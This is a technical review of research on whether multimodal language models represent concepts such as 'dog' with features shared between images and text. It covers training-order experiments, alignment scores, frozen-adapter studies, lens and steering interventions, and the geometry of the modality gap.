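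Their models that started from random weights did badly, and with the total fixed at 28 billion tokens, adding more captions made them worse at both vision and text tasks. When Keh and colleagues started from the 80% version instead, more captions improved vision scores, as long as some text remained in the mixture. They conclude that early text-only training is important. But 28 billion tokens is very little for a 1.4-billion-parameter model to learn language and vision from scratch, and they expect that longer training would help. The models in Meta's timing experiment trained on more than 35 times as many tokens.

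The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a better-matched test. Kimi K2.5 is a large multimodal model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its developers compared three points at which images could enter training, and used a higher proportion of image data in the runs where images entered later.

| Images enter after | Share of image data | Vision knowledge | Vision reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
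|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of training | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

The developers fixed the total budget of vision and text tokens. If the proportions apply from when images are introduced, the amount of image data is also fixed, because 10% of the whole run, 20% of half the run and 50% of a fifth of the run each equal 10% of the total. Starting early still gave the best result on all three vision measures, beating the latest start by 4.8 points in vision reasoning. This is the strongest evidence for an early start among these timing studies. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the delay from that of the higher concentration of image data that comes with it, and a sudden switch to half image data could itself be disruptive.

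"0%" also doesn't necessarily mean random weights. According to NVIDIA, the released Kimi K2.5 was made by continuing to train an existing model, Kimi-K2-Base, on about 15 trillion mixed tokens. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists Kimi K2.5 among early-fusion models, while *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of late fusion.

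Liew and colleagues also kept the amount of data fixed, but found that a late start gave a lower loss on images, though a higher loss on text. The advantage on images shrinks with the square root of model size, so a model ten times larger keeps only about a third of it. The lower image loss also didn't lead to better scores on vision benchmarks, which may be why Kimi's results favor an early start instead.

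Their analysis also gives an estimate of how much text helps a model learn to predict captions. They calculate an effective amount of training data:

D = w · T + (R + w · (1 − R)) · M

T is the number of tokens in the text-only phase, M is the number in the mixed phase that follows, and R is the share of captions in that mixture. The weight w is how much a text token is worth compared with a caption token. It was 0.013, so 100 text tokens were worth about 1.3 caption tokens. For documents that mix images with running text, w was 1.34.

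After the same number of training steps with captions, models with different amounts of earlier text training had the same caption loss as a model that started from scratch. The earlier text seems to have neither helped nor hindered them. This counts against strong versions of the second and third views, although most of these models had only 300 million parameters and the captions were short descriptions from the web.

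### Quieter image pathways

To find out how starting image training late changes a model internally, the Meta researchers also took text-only models that had trained on 0, 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens and trained each on another 200 billion, half text and half image data. The image data was for captioning in one series of runs and for generation in the other. The feed-forward networks for image tokens started from random weights in every run, so they didn't inherit different amounts of earlier training.

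The researchers then made four measurements. During training, they recorded the length of the activations in the image feed-forward networks, averaged over 100,000 steps. They measured these networks again while the trained models captioned or generated images, this time adjusting for size:

r = ‖a‖ / √n

Here a is the network's output and n is the number of values in it. They also measured the length of the learned vectors for the two tokens that mark the beginning and end of an image, both of which pass through the text feed-forward networks. Finally, they measured the share of attention that goes to image tokens, from text tokens during captioning and from other image tokens during generation.

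All four fell as the text-only phase grew longer. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* introduces the term "vision laziness" for this pattern. The researchers conclude that late-start models have underdeveloped image pathways and depend on what they learned from language. They suggest this may explain the lower visual scores in the timing experiment.

The smaller activations could also mean that late-start models share more features. In a late-start model, the shared attention has already learned from text to combine information, such as an object and its colour. If it can do the same with image vectors, the image feed-forward network has less to add to the residual stream. A model trained from scratch may need larger outputs from that network because it builds image features that have no counterpart in text.

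A low share of attention on image tokens is also ambiguous, because information about the image can reach the text through other tokens. In Chameleon, for example, text tokens can get an animal's identity from the end-of-image token alone. The models also differ in language ability. The one with no text-only phase trained on 200 billion tokens in total, while the one with the longest text-only phase trained on 1 trillion. A model that is better at language can predict more of a caption's words without the picture. This is consistent with the researchers' point about dependence on language, but it doesn't mean that the model represents the picture poorly.

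Weight decay, which the researchers used in training, may be a simpler explanation for the shorter vectors of the two image markers. It pulls weights towards zero unless the training data counteracts it. If the markers were already in the vocabulary during text-only training, their vectors may have shrunk throughout that phase because there were no images to mark.

None of the four measures counts shared features, since none compares a direction at image tokens with one at text tokens. To help decide between the two readings, researchers could find a "dog" direction in text and subtract it from the image tokens. If late-start models reuse text features for images, this should damage their captions of dogs more than it damages those of a model trained from scratch.

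### Does a concept carry over?

The Meta study comes closer to testing shared features in an experiment with CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of simple coloured objects. The researchers can remove a concept from one task and keep it in another. For example, a model might learn about yellow objects from captions and questions but never be trained to generate images of them. If joint training produces a single "yellow" feature that serves both tasks, the model should be able to generate yellow objects anyway.

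It couldn't, and was no more accurate than a model that had never encountered yellow in either task. Colours and shapes also failed to carry over from generation to answering questions. Spatial relations, size and number carried over from understanding to generation, but only number carried over in the other direction, and only slightly. Joint training therefore doesn't automatically make everything a model learns about a concept available in both tasks.

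This doesn't prove that the features are separate. A model may represent yellow the same way in pictures and words but have had no practice in producing it. When the researchers put the missing colours and shapes back into training, models that had previously generated them learned to answer questions about them faster than models with no earlier exposure. Their average accuracy over this period was 13 to 27 percentage points higher. Learning to generate the colours and shapes had therefore helped with understanding them, but only once training on them resumed. Earlier practice in answering questions made no difference to learning to generate colours, and little difference for shapes.

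### Neurons that respond to both

In *Better Together*, Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025) report finding individual neurons that respond coherently to both images and text after joint training, even though the training data never paired an image with its description. They pass images and text alternately through one shared network, which takes its inputs from pretrained encoders such as DINOv2 for images and OpenLLaMA for text. The system as a whole therefore isn't trained from scratch.

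They support their method with a simple mathematical model. It assumes that an image X and a text Y both depend on some common factors, θc, as well as on factors that affect only one of them:

X = Ac · θc + Ax · θx + noise

Y = Bc · θc + By · θy + noise

The other capital letters stand for known matrices. Fisher information measures how precisely a set of data determines an unknown quantity. Because the image and text samples are independent, their information about the common factors adds up:

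I(θc) = I_X(θc) + I_Y(θc)

Text can therefore improve a model's estimate of factors that also matter for images, even when no text describes any of the images. In a neural network, both kinds of data adjust the same weights, so the network may learn the common factors once for both. The result explains why a network might benefit from both modalities. But because a sum is the same in any order, it doesn't explain why the network would need them at the same time. Gupta and colleagues also report successful transfer when they start an image model from the weights of a pretrained language model, which fits the third view better than this one.

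These neurons are active in both modalities, but they are shared features only if they also have a matching effect on the output. In some of the experiments, the same classifier also predicts labels for both images and texts. When an image and a text have the same label, the network has a direct incentive to treat them alike, which a model that only predicts the next token lacks.

### Effects on text-only tasks

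Training on images can also change how a model performs on text alone. Wu and colleagues trained models from random weights, using a single layer instead of a vision encoder to map image patches into the transformer. The models came in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. All were trained on 250 billion tokens of text, and some also received up to 75 billion tokens of image-text data. The added data hardly changed the average score on 16 text benchmarks. But on two spatial reasoning tests, with mazes and maps presented only as text, the models with the most image-text data did consistently better than the text-only ones. The difference was marginal in the smallest models and grew with size.

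Wu and colleagues infer that these models use spatial structure learned from images when they process text. The experiment on Chameleon's text-only navigation also supports this inference. However, the image-text data includes text, some of which probably describes where things are. The models trained on all of the image-text data also saw 30% more tokens. No model trained on its images after its text, so the experiment can't show that a model has to train on both at the same time.

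In *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) continued training existing models on text and on images of pages from scientific documents. A frozen vision encoder converts each page into a series of vectors, and the model learns to predict each vector from those before it. The training doesn't pair the pages with captions or with their own text.

They measured the effect on Qwen3.5, which could already process images before this training. For 100 pages, they compared the last-layer activations for an image of the page with those for its text, averaging each over all tokens.

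| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the image average and the text average | 1.665 | 0.661 |
| Cosine similarity between a page's image and its text | 0.631 | 0.907 |
| Linear CKA, which compares how pages relate to one another in each modality | 0.657 | 0.745 |
| Pages with the same nearest neighbour in both modalities | 0.140 | 0.310 |

The distance between the averages fell by 60%, but that distance also depends on how long the vectors are. The last row is more informative about content. For each page, the researchers checked whether the most similar page among the images was also the most similar among the texts. The two matched for 14% of pages before training and still only 31% after, where chance would give about 1%.

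An image of a page contains the words that the researchers compare it with, so the closer match may reflect better reading of printed text. A photograph of a dog might not move closer to the word "dog" in the same way. For these four measures, the researchers didn't include a comparison with a model that continued training on text alone, so the images may not be responsible for all of the change. Zhang and colleagues did include a comparison in another test, in which the model has to match each page image with the right text out of 100. It was right 99% of the time after training on page images, against 64% for the comparison model. They label the comparison model in their table as trained further on text, but call it the original model in their discussion.

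The same method worked on Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1, two models that had learned only from text. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions without images, Llama 3.1 scored 39.71 before the additional training. Training on the pages as text raised its score to 43.88, and training on them as images raised it to 47.10. The rest of the additional training data was the same in both cases. Images introduced only after text pretraining could therefore still improve a model's answers to text questions.

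## The view that a text-trained model already has the features images need

Photographs and sentences describe the same world. Dogs appear with leads, parks and owners in both, so a model could learn much the same relations between these things from either one. On the third view, the order of training therefore matters little, because a language model has already learned from text the features that images need, and an adapter only has to connect each picture to the right ones.

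### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to images and text.

They support the idea with a proof about a simplified world. It consists of separate events, each of which produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. A model learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations picked at random. With enough data, its vectors for two observations a and b satisfy

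f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Things that often occur together therefore get similar vectors. Because each event has one image and one sentence, the probabilities are the same in both modalities, and a model of either modality learns the same pattern of similarities.

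Real captions don't meet this condition because they omit most of what a photograph shows and, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge, no photograph can express "I believe in the freedom of speech". In addition, the proof covers models that learn by contrasting pairs, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token.

To test the hypothesis on real models, the researchers used images from Wikipedia and their captions. For each image i, they found the k most similar images according to a vision model, N_image(i). They then found the k captions most similar to its own caption according to a language model, N_text(i). The alignment score is the average overlap:

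m = average over i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Language models that were better at predicting text had higher scores. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this reflects a strong match obscured by noise or a weak match.

If every pair of images had the same dot product as the corresponding pair of captions, the image vectors would be a rotation of the caption vectors, and a single matrix such as LLaVA's W could map images onto text. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which one linear layer was enough to connect a vision model to a language model for captioning and answering questions. They suggest that paired images and text may help mainly by reducing the number of examples a model needs.

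However, rotating one model's vectors leaves the alignment score unchanged, so a high score can't show that "dog" has the same direction in both models. The neighbourhood overlap in Chameleon has the same limitation.

### How close separately trained models are

The score also depends on how researchers calculate it. They usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score by luck. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) therefore calibrates scores against those expected when there is no real alignment. Citing that work, *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the reported convergence may partly reflect spurious correlations. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between a model's performance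 and its alignment appears only with the nearest-neighbour score.

In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues repeated the measurement with newer models and added several reference points. They took 1,024 images with captions and compared the 10 nearest neighbours of each, so chance would give a score of about 0.01. They paired DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models that learn from images without captions, with text models such as Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

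On two datasets with clear, human-written captions, these pairs scored above 0.3. They scored higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match images with text, but lower than Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer model trained on both images and text. Pairs of models from the same modality scored about 0.5. The comparison may be slightly unfair to CLIP and SigLIP 2 on the dataset with long captions, which had to be split to fit those two models' text encoders. But the separately trained models also scored higher than those two on MS-COCO, where captions are short.

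These results partly support the third view. Models that never trained together can group scenes at least as consistently as some models trained for that purpose. Still, a score of 0.3 means only about three of the ten nearest neighbours agree. The match also seems to involve a small part of each model. On the Wikipedia captions, Herbst and colleagues captured most of it with about 100 dimensions, while the language models' vectors have between 1,536 and 5,120.

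The link between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision models is less general than Huh and colleagues suggested. On DOCCI, the dataset with long captions, language models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were also better aligned with DINOv3 (correlation 0.66). The correlation was weaker with short, noisy captions, and scores on a mathematics test were not significantly related to alignment.

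### What a model learns about images from text

A more practical test is to vary a language model's training text and measure how well the model then works with images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on text alone. They then connected each model to a vision encoder and tested it on 16 visual benchmarks. Scores generally rose with both model size and the amount of training text.

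The kind of text mattered too. In one set of experiments, Han and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens each and varied only the mix of text. Visual scores improved steadily with more code, mathematics and scientific reasoning, until these made up about 75% of the mix. Descriptions of objects, colours and spatial relations also helped, but a small amount was enough.

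Han and colleagues conclude that models learn two kinds of "visual prior" from text, meaning knowledge that later helps with images. One is a general ability to reason, which models can apply to pictures. The other helps with perception, such as recognising small objects, and seems to come from training on varied web pages. Perception also depended more than reasoning did on the vision encoder and on later training with images.

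This doesn't necessarily conflict with Liew and colleagues' finding that earlier text training gave no advantage on captions, since predicting a short web caption may require little of the reasoning these benchmarks test.

Most of these results are benchmark scores, and a model that reasons better may answer more questions about a picture without representing the picture any differently. The reasoning itself was often poor, even with more code in the training text. When Han and colleagues raised the share of code from 0% to 100%, the proportion of visual explanations that another model rated as sound rose only from 4.5% to 9.5%.

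They also measured alignment with three vision models using nearest neighbours. Alignment generally rose with the share of reasoning text in the training data, but fell when the model was trained only on reasoning text. This is closer to evidence about features, though it has the same limitation as the other alignment scores. Adaptation also included fine-tuning on about 2 million examples with images, when the language models could have learned new visual features.

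### A frozen language model

In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connect a frozen vision encoder from the multimodal model Kimi K2.6 to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They also freeze GLM-5.2 and train only the adapter between the two, which has about 50 million parameters. Because GLM-5.2's weights never change, they can't have learned new features from images. The adapter has to produce vectors that GLM-5.2's existing layers can use.

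The researchers first trained the adapter on 131,072 conversations about images. They then used reinforcement learning on 16,384 mathematics problems presented as pictures, rewarding correct answers and reasoning in the required format. They tested the resulting system with and without the images. MMMU and the harder MMMU-Pro contain university-level questions about figures and pictures, while BLINK tests visual perception. The table gives accuracy in percent.

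| Benchmark | Random guessing | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 |
| BLINK, tasks with one image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 |
| BLINK, tasks with several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 |

On MMMU-Pro, GLM-5.2 answers 42.3% of questions correctly from the text alone. The images add 14.5 points, which is the better measure of what the adapter contributes. Some of the largest gains on BLINK are in judging spatial relations and relative depth, so the benefit extends beyond naming objects.

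On tasks with several images, the gain is only 1.8 points. The adapter had trained on one image at a time, and 44.5% of the responses contained no usable answer, so the scoring program chose one at random. This looks more like a failure to handle the input than proof that GLM-5.2 lacks the right features.

Further training of the adapter supports that reading. Lee and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples of matching points between two pictures, and combined the pictures into a single image for the BLINK test. Accuracy on this task rose from 26.2% to 56.4% while GLM-5.2 remained frozen. Separate training on judging how similar pictures look and on comparing art styles brought gains of 26.7 and 23.1 points. Some tasks improved much less, such as comparing how much light two surfaces reflect, where accuracy rose from 27.6% to 35.8%. Text may teach little that helps with this kind of judgement.

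The researchers also trained adapters for four frozen Qwen3 language models, using the same encoder and training data. MMMU-Pro accuracy rose from 31.9% with 4 billion parameters to 45.3% with 14 billion, then levelled off. Accuracy without images stayed flat. Larger language models therefore made better use of what the encoder provided, as one would expect if training on text had taught them more that applies to images.

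### Where "dog" first appears

GLM-5.2 could contribute to recognising a dog in two ways. It could gradually combine information about fur and shapes from the adapter into a "dog" feature. Or the encoder could already have identified the dog, so that GLM-5.2 only has to connect the result to the word "dog" and to what it has learned about dogs. Lee and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with two methods for interpreting the vectors at each layer.

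The simpler one is the logit lens. A language model scores each word w by comparing the final vector in the residual stream with a learned output vector for that word, u(w). The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer ℓ, as if it were the last:

score = u(w) · h(ℓ)

On a photograph of a dog on grass, this method ranks "grass" above "dog" on almost every patch in the early layers. "Dog" doesn't rank higher on the dog's patches until the middle layers, which suggests that GLM-5.2 itself builds the concept of a dog.

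The Jacobian lens takes the remaining layers into account. For each word, it calculates how much a small change in any part of h(ℓ) would change the word's final score:

v(w, ℓ) = average of ∂(u(w) · h(final)) / ∂h(ℓ)

score = v(w, ℓ) · h(ℓ)

Lee and colleagues averaged these derivatives over 23 images. With this method, the dog's patches favour "dog" from layer 12 of 78, while the grass patches still favour "grass".

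The two lenses can give different results because a model doesn't have to represent a concept in the same direction at every layer. Suppose the model represents "dog" in one direction at layer 12, and later layers turn it towards the output vector for "dog". The logit lens compares activations only with the output vector, so it doesn't detect "dog" until the turn is nearly complete. The Jacobian lens uses the direction that later layers will turn into the output vector, so it can detect "dog" earlier.

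The logit lens also tends to show which word might come next rather than what an image token contains. In an example from *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), it produced "potato" for a patch showing a couch.

Two photographs with grass backgrounds are a small sample, so Lee and colleagues added a control with six photographs of dogs and six of cats. The Jacobian lens distinguished the animals from the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it often favoured "dog" on patches showing a cat. But the Jacobian lens found no comparable early signal in three smaller Qwen3 models, so the early appearance of "dog" may be specific to GLM-5.2 or to how its adapter was trained.

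A linear probe also suggests that the vision side does much of the recognition. At the adapter's output, before any layer of GLM-5.2, the probe separated object patches from background patches with an AUC of 0.96. GLM-5.2's layers raised the AUC by at most 0.03. But separating an object from its background is easier than identifying it as a dog, so the probe alone can't show that the concept of a dog is already present at the adapter's output.

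### Changing a dog into a cat

An intervention provides stronger evidence that the Jacobian directions matter. Lee and colleagues took photographs of dogs and added the "cat" direction to the residual stream at the dog's image tokens:

h → h + α · s · v / ‖v‖

Here s is the average length of the activations at those tokens, and α sets the size of the change. With α at 0.2, "cat" overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests, each on one image at one layer, and the written answers changed too. The model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases. A random direction of the same size changed at most one result in 24, as did the output vector that the logit lens uses for "cat".

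This goes further than activation patching because it changes one direction and leaves most of the other information in place. It meets part of the definition of a shared feature, since the direction is active for the concept in images and affects the answer. The corresponding test in text is missing. The researchers added the "cat" direction to the text of the question, where it had no effect, but a question about what a picture shows doesn't describe a dog. They would need to add the direction at the word "dog" in a written description and see whether the model answered as if the text were about a cat.

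The image tokens don't enter GLM-5.2 as ordinary words. Lee and colleagues found that each token's highest cosine similarity to any word vector in the vocabulary averaged 0.059, almost the same as the 0.057 they got with random vectors. The cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token was 0.02 on entering the model and rose to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer. As with LLaVA, a component common to all tokens could produce much of this rise, and the two groups remained largely separable at the last layer.

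A similar rise in LLaVA could have come from training the language model on images. GLM-5.2 had no such training, so its existing layers must be able to bring image and text activations closer together when an adapter supplies suitable vectors.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the concepts come from the vision side and that GLM-5.2's layers translate them into words. If they are right, the third view needs some adjustment, because the language model may supply the knowledge and reasoning that apply to a dog but not the feature that first identifies a dog in the picture.

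### Neurons in two Qwen models

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for reuse, by comparing the multimodal model Qwen2.5-7B-VL with a text-only relative, the mathematics model Qwen2.5-7B-Math. The text model solved written arithmetic problems, and the multimodal model solved geometry problems with diagrams.

Cui and colleagues define a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix. They counted a neuron as active if setting its weights to zero changed the result by more than a threshold. Of the 6,312 neurons active in at least one of the two models, 4,703 (74.5%) were active in both. Most were in the matrices that produce attention keys.

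This overlap is likely because both models started from the same Qwen2.5 language model, so each neuron in one began with the same weights as the neuron in the same position in the other. Before their later training, the overlap would have been complete for identical inputs. The 74.5% overlap shows that much of the original network remained in use, but it doesn't show that text and images would have led two independent models to the same neurons.

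Cui and colleagues report a lower overlap of 48.0% for LLaVA-Next-8B and DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B. They describe the two models as having different language backbones, but they also list both as based on LLaMA3. Matching neurons by position would make little sense for models that didn't start from the same network, because the order of neurons in a network trained from scratch is arbitrary.

The geometry problems also include written questions and the model's written reasoning, so many of the common neurons may have been active because both models were processing text. Switching off all the common neurons reduced every benchmark score to zero, even on a yes-or-no test, where guessing should do much better. These neurons seem necessary for any sensible output, so it is hard to link them to a particular concept in images.

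The study's model-merging experiment is better evidence for the third view. Cui and colleagues transferred some of the mathematics model's weight changes into the common neurons of Qwen2.5-7B-VL, and the latter's score on visual mathematics problems rose from 37.5 to 42.1. What one model learned from text can therefore help a related model with images, at least in mathematics.

### Language in the vision encoder

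The main objection to the GLM-5.2 result is that its encoder came from Kimi K2.6, another multimodal model. Kimi K2.6 has to describe pictures in words, so its encoder has probably learned to produce vectors that make this easy. If so, language has already shaped those vectors, and GLM-5.2's success doesn't show that features learned from text alone match features learned from images alone.

Lee and colleagues also gave the adapter a head start by beginning with Kimi's own, which already produced vectors that a language model could use. To convert it for another model, they calculated the linear map, plus a constant, that best turned Kimi's word vectors into the new model's. For the Qwen3 models, they report a poor fit, with a relative squared error of 0.77 to 0.89, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting zero for every vector. Much of the match therefore had to come from further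 training. The poor fit is also a reason to doubt a strong form of the platonic hypothesis, since even the word vectors of two language models weren't close to linear copies of each other.

Han and colleagues partly answer the objection. They repeated their experiments on reasoning text with DINOv2 and MAE, two encoders that learn from images without captions. Scores on reasoning tasks rose in nearly the same way with all three encoders, so this benefit doesn't depend on an encoder trained with language. Results on perception tasks varied by encoder, so the objection remains strongest for features such as "dog", which a model needs to recognise what is in a picture.

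A better test would connect frozen GLM-5.2 to DINOv2 through an adapter with random initial weights. The adapter would still learn from written answers, but it processes each image vector separately, so it can't combine information from different patches. If the "dog" direction again appeared in early layers, Kimi's training could no longer explain it.

### Would joint training produce the same features?

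Even a successful test of that kind would show only that a model can use features learned from text to process images, not that a model trained on both from the start would have learned the same features. Such a model might develop a "dog" feature that includes details of appearance that text rarely mentions, especially if it also has to generate images. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to joint training, where it is hard to identify what a model learned from language alone.

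The platonic hypothesis predicts that capable models, whatever they train on, will converge in how they arrange concepts relative to one another. It doesn't predict that they will represent each concept with the same direction. Chameleon's separate regions are therefore compatible with the hypothesis, and the order of training could still affect whether a model has one "dog" feature or two.

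## Whether image and text activations can lie apart and still share features

Image and text activations can lie far apart and still share features, because a feature is a direction and two separate groups of points can vary along the same direction. The wide separation between image and text activations in Chameleon and Emu3, known as the modality gap, is the main evidence that joint training from scratch keeps images and text apart, but it does not rule out shared features.

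### Two small examples

The vectors below are made up for illustration and have three numbers each, while those in a real model have thousands. Let c = 1 stand for "dog" and c = −1 for "bicycle".

In the first example, an image token is (3, 0, c) and a text token is (0, 3, c). The first two numbers depend only on the modality, and the third depends only on the concept. The cosine similarity between a dog image and a dog text is

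cos = (3·0 + 0·3 + 1·1) / (√10 · √10) = 0.1

The distance between them is √(3² + 3²) = 4.24, while a dog image and a bicycle image are only 2 apart. A clustering algorithm would put the images in one cluster and the texts in the other. The modalities look separate by both measures, but the third number represents the concept in the same way in images and texts.

Mean-centring reveals this by subtracting the average image vector from every image vector and the average text vector from every text vector. Here the averages are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), so both kinds of token become (0, 0, c). The cosine between a dog image and a dog text is now 1.

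In the second example, an image token is (3, c, 0) and a text token is (3, 0, c), so the concept is in the second number for images and the third for text. A dog image and a dog text still have a cosine of 0.9, entirely because the first number is 3 for every token. The image and text averages are both (3, 0, 0), so centring sets the first number to 0 and the cosine falls to 0.

| | First example | Second example |
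|---|---|---|
| Cosine, dog image and dog text | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Cosine, dog image and bicycle text | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Distance, dog image and dog text | 4.24 | 1.41 |
| Distance, dog image and bicycle image | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine after centring, dog image and dog text | 1 | 0 |

Centring works this neatly only because both modalities contain the same mix of dogs and bicycles. If every photograph showed a dog, the average image would be (3, 0, 1), and subtracting it would remove "dog" along with the modality. Real modalities also differ in more than their averages. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that in models with separate image and text encoders, like CLIP, the difference in averages explains most of the gap, but not the whole mismatch between the two sets of vectors.

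Whether the gap matters in practice depends on the task, as *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) argues by splitting the similarity score into parts. Take the direction v from the average text to the average image, scaled to length 1. Any vector z has a part along v, of size β = z · v, and a remainder z⊥. The dot product of an image x and a text t is then

x · t = β(x) · β(t) + x⊥ · t⊥

In the first example, the first term is −4.5 for every image-text pair. When a model ranks captions for one photograph, this term shifts every score equally and can't change the order. But the gap does affect the order when the model searches images and captions together, because a dog image has a cosine of 0.8 with a bicycle image and only 0.1 with a dog text.

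### Which measurements bear on shared features

Neither low nor rising cosine similarity between image and text activations settles whether a model has shared features. Serra and colleagues found low similarity and perfectly separated clusters in Chameleon. The first example would produce the same results, but so could a model with no shared features. The rising similarity in LLaVA and GLM-5.2 could come from a component common to all tokens, as in the second example.

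The nearest-neighbour scores behind the platonic representation hypothesis can't settle it either, since they would be perfect in both examples.

A more useful measure compares image and text activations directly, to see whether matching pairs are more similar than mismatched ones. Testing how any shared features affect the output still requires an intervention.

### Matched and mismatched captions in Chameleon and LLaVA

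Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in Chameleon-7B and LLaVA-7B in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They propose that a model's middle layers represent inputs with the same meaning near one another, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, code or images.

They took 1,000 MS-COCO photographs with their captions and calculated, at each layer,

difference = average cos(image, its own caption) − average cos(image, another caption)

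This measure correctly gives 0.1 − (−0.1) = 0.2 in the first worked example and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 in the second. In both Chameleon and LLaVA, photographs were more similar to their own captions than to other captions. Chameleon's image and text activations are therefore related, even though they are nearly at right angles overall. This result also shows more than neighbourhood overlap does, because a dot product depends only on the components two vectors have along the same directions. Some of the information about a picture's content must lie along directions that Chameleon also uses for text.

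The comparison doesn't identify those directions. They might represent "dog", or something as broad as whether a scene is indoors. The result may also depend on the choice of token. For sentences, Wu and colleagues used the activation at the last token. If they did the same for images, Chameleon's result may apply to the end-of-image token and not the image tokens.

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to individual image tokens. In both models, nouns from the photograph's own caption scored higher than nouns from an unrelated caption. The researchers then compared each image token with MS-COCO's label for the object in that part of the photograph. LLaVA's image tokens matched this label much better than a random one. In Chameleon, this happened at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

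In Chameleon, then, whole images match their captions to some extent, but there is little sign that a patch matches the name of the object in it. This fits Serra and colleagues' finding that the model's image tokens gradually stop encoding the animal after layer 10. Finding little sign of a patch-level match is weak evidence against shared features, though, because the logit lens could miss information in Chameleon as it did in GLM-5.2.

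Wu and colleagues also intervened on Chameleon, though not on LLaVA. They showed it images with two plain colours, such as red and blue, and tried to make it report a third colour in place of one of them. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the activations at all the image tokens of one colour with

u(new colour) − u(old colour)

where u is a word's output vector. They counted a trial as successful only if Chameleon then named both the new colour and the one they had left alone. This requirement guards against an intervention that simply makes the model more likely to produce the word "green" whatever the question. At the best layers, more than 80% of the 48 trials succeeded.

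So Chameleon can use a direction taken from text when it appears at image tokens. But the experiment overwrites the whole activation at those tokens, and Chameleon may normally represent a green patch along another direction. Adding only the "green" direction to the existing activation, as Lee and colleagues did with "cat" in GLM-5.2, would come closer to testing a shared feature. The experiment also covers only red, green, blue and black, because Chameleon couldn't reliably recognise other colours even without an intervention.

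### Making pictures from text vectors

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) created images to match words, whereas both of the previous experiments started with existing images. They studied Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer adapter-based model whose vision encoder stayed frozen while the language model learned to use images.

The method uses a form of centring. To get a vector for a word such as "Jupiter", the researchers record its activation at a chosen layer and subtract the average for 100 other words. From each image token, they subtract the average image token of a plain grey picture:

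text vector = a(word) − average of a over 100 words

image vector = p − average of p over a grey image

They then start with a grey picture and change it over 600 steps to increase the cosine similarity between the word's vector and a weighted average of the image vectors. This optimisation can easily produce meaningless patterns that happen to give the right activations in one model. To discourage this, they build the picture from layers of coarse and fine detail, and randomly shift it and add noise as they optimise it. Finally, they ask a separate model, GPT-5, what the picture shows.

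The researchers tested over 100 concepts. With vectors from layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animal pictures, about 70% of the season pictures and half of the activity pictures. It recognised only around 25% of the cities, objects and sports in the early layers, and almost no famous people or nationalities. These figures come from questions that named the category, such as "What animal is in the image?" This hint makes some categories much easier, since a random guess at the season is right a quarter of the time. Without hints, GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals.

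In adapter-based models, the gap between image and text activations is widest in the early layers, yet an activation there for an animal's name contains enough information to produce a recognisable picture of the animal. But some pictures contain the written name of the concept, and Wybitul and colleagues didn't count how many. A picture of the letters "dog" may match the word because Gemma can read text in images. In that case, image and text would share a feature for the word, but that feature wouldn't necessarily represent the animal's appearance.

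The success rate fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 and recovered only partly after that. A simpler test suggests a problem with the similarity measure at those layers. The researchers compared the words "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of random noise. In the early and late layers, each word was more similar to photographs of the right fruit. In the middle layers, both words were more similar to noise than to any photographs. Centring on a grey image could contribute to this, because the subtraction doesn't remove what photographs have in common but a grey image lacks. When the researchers repeated the animal test on InternVL 3 8B, another adapter-based model, the success rate had no such drop.

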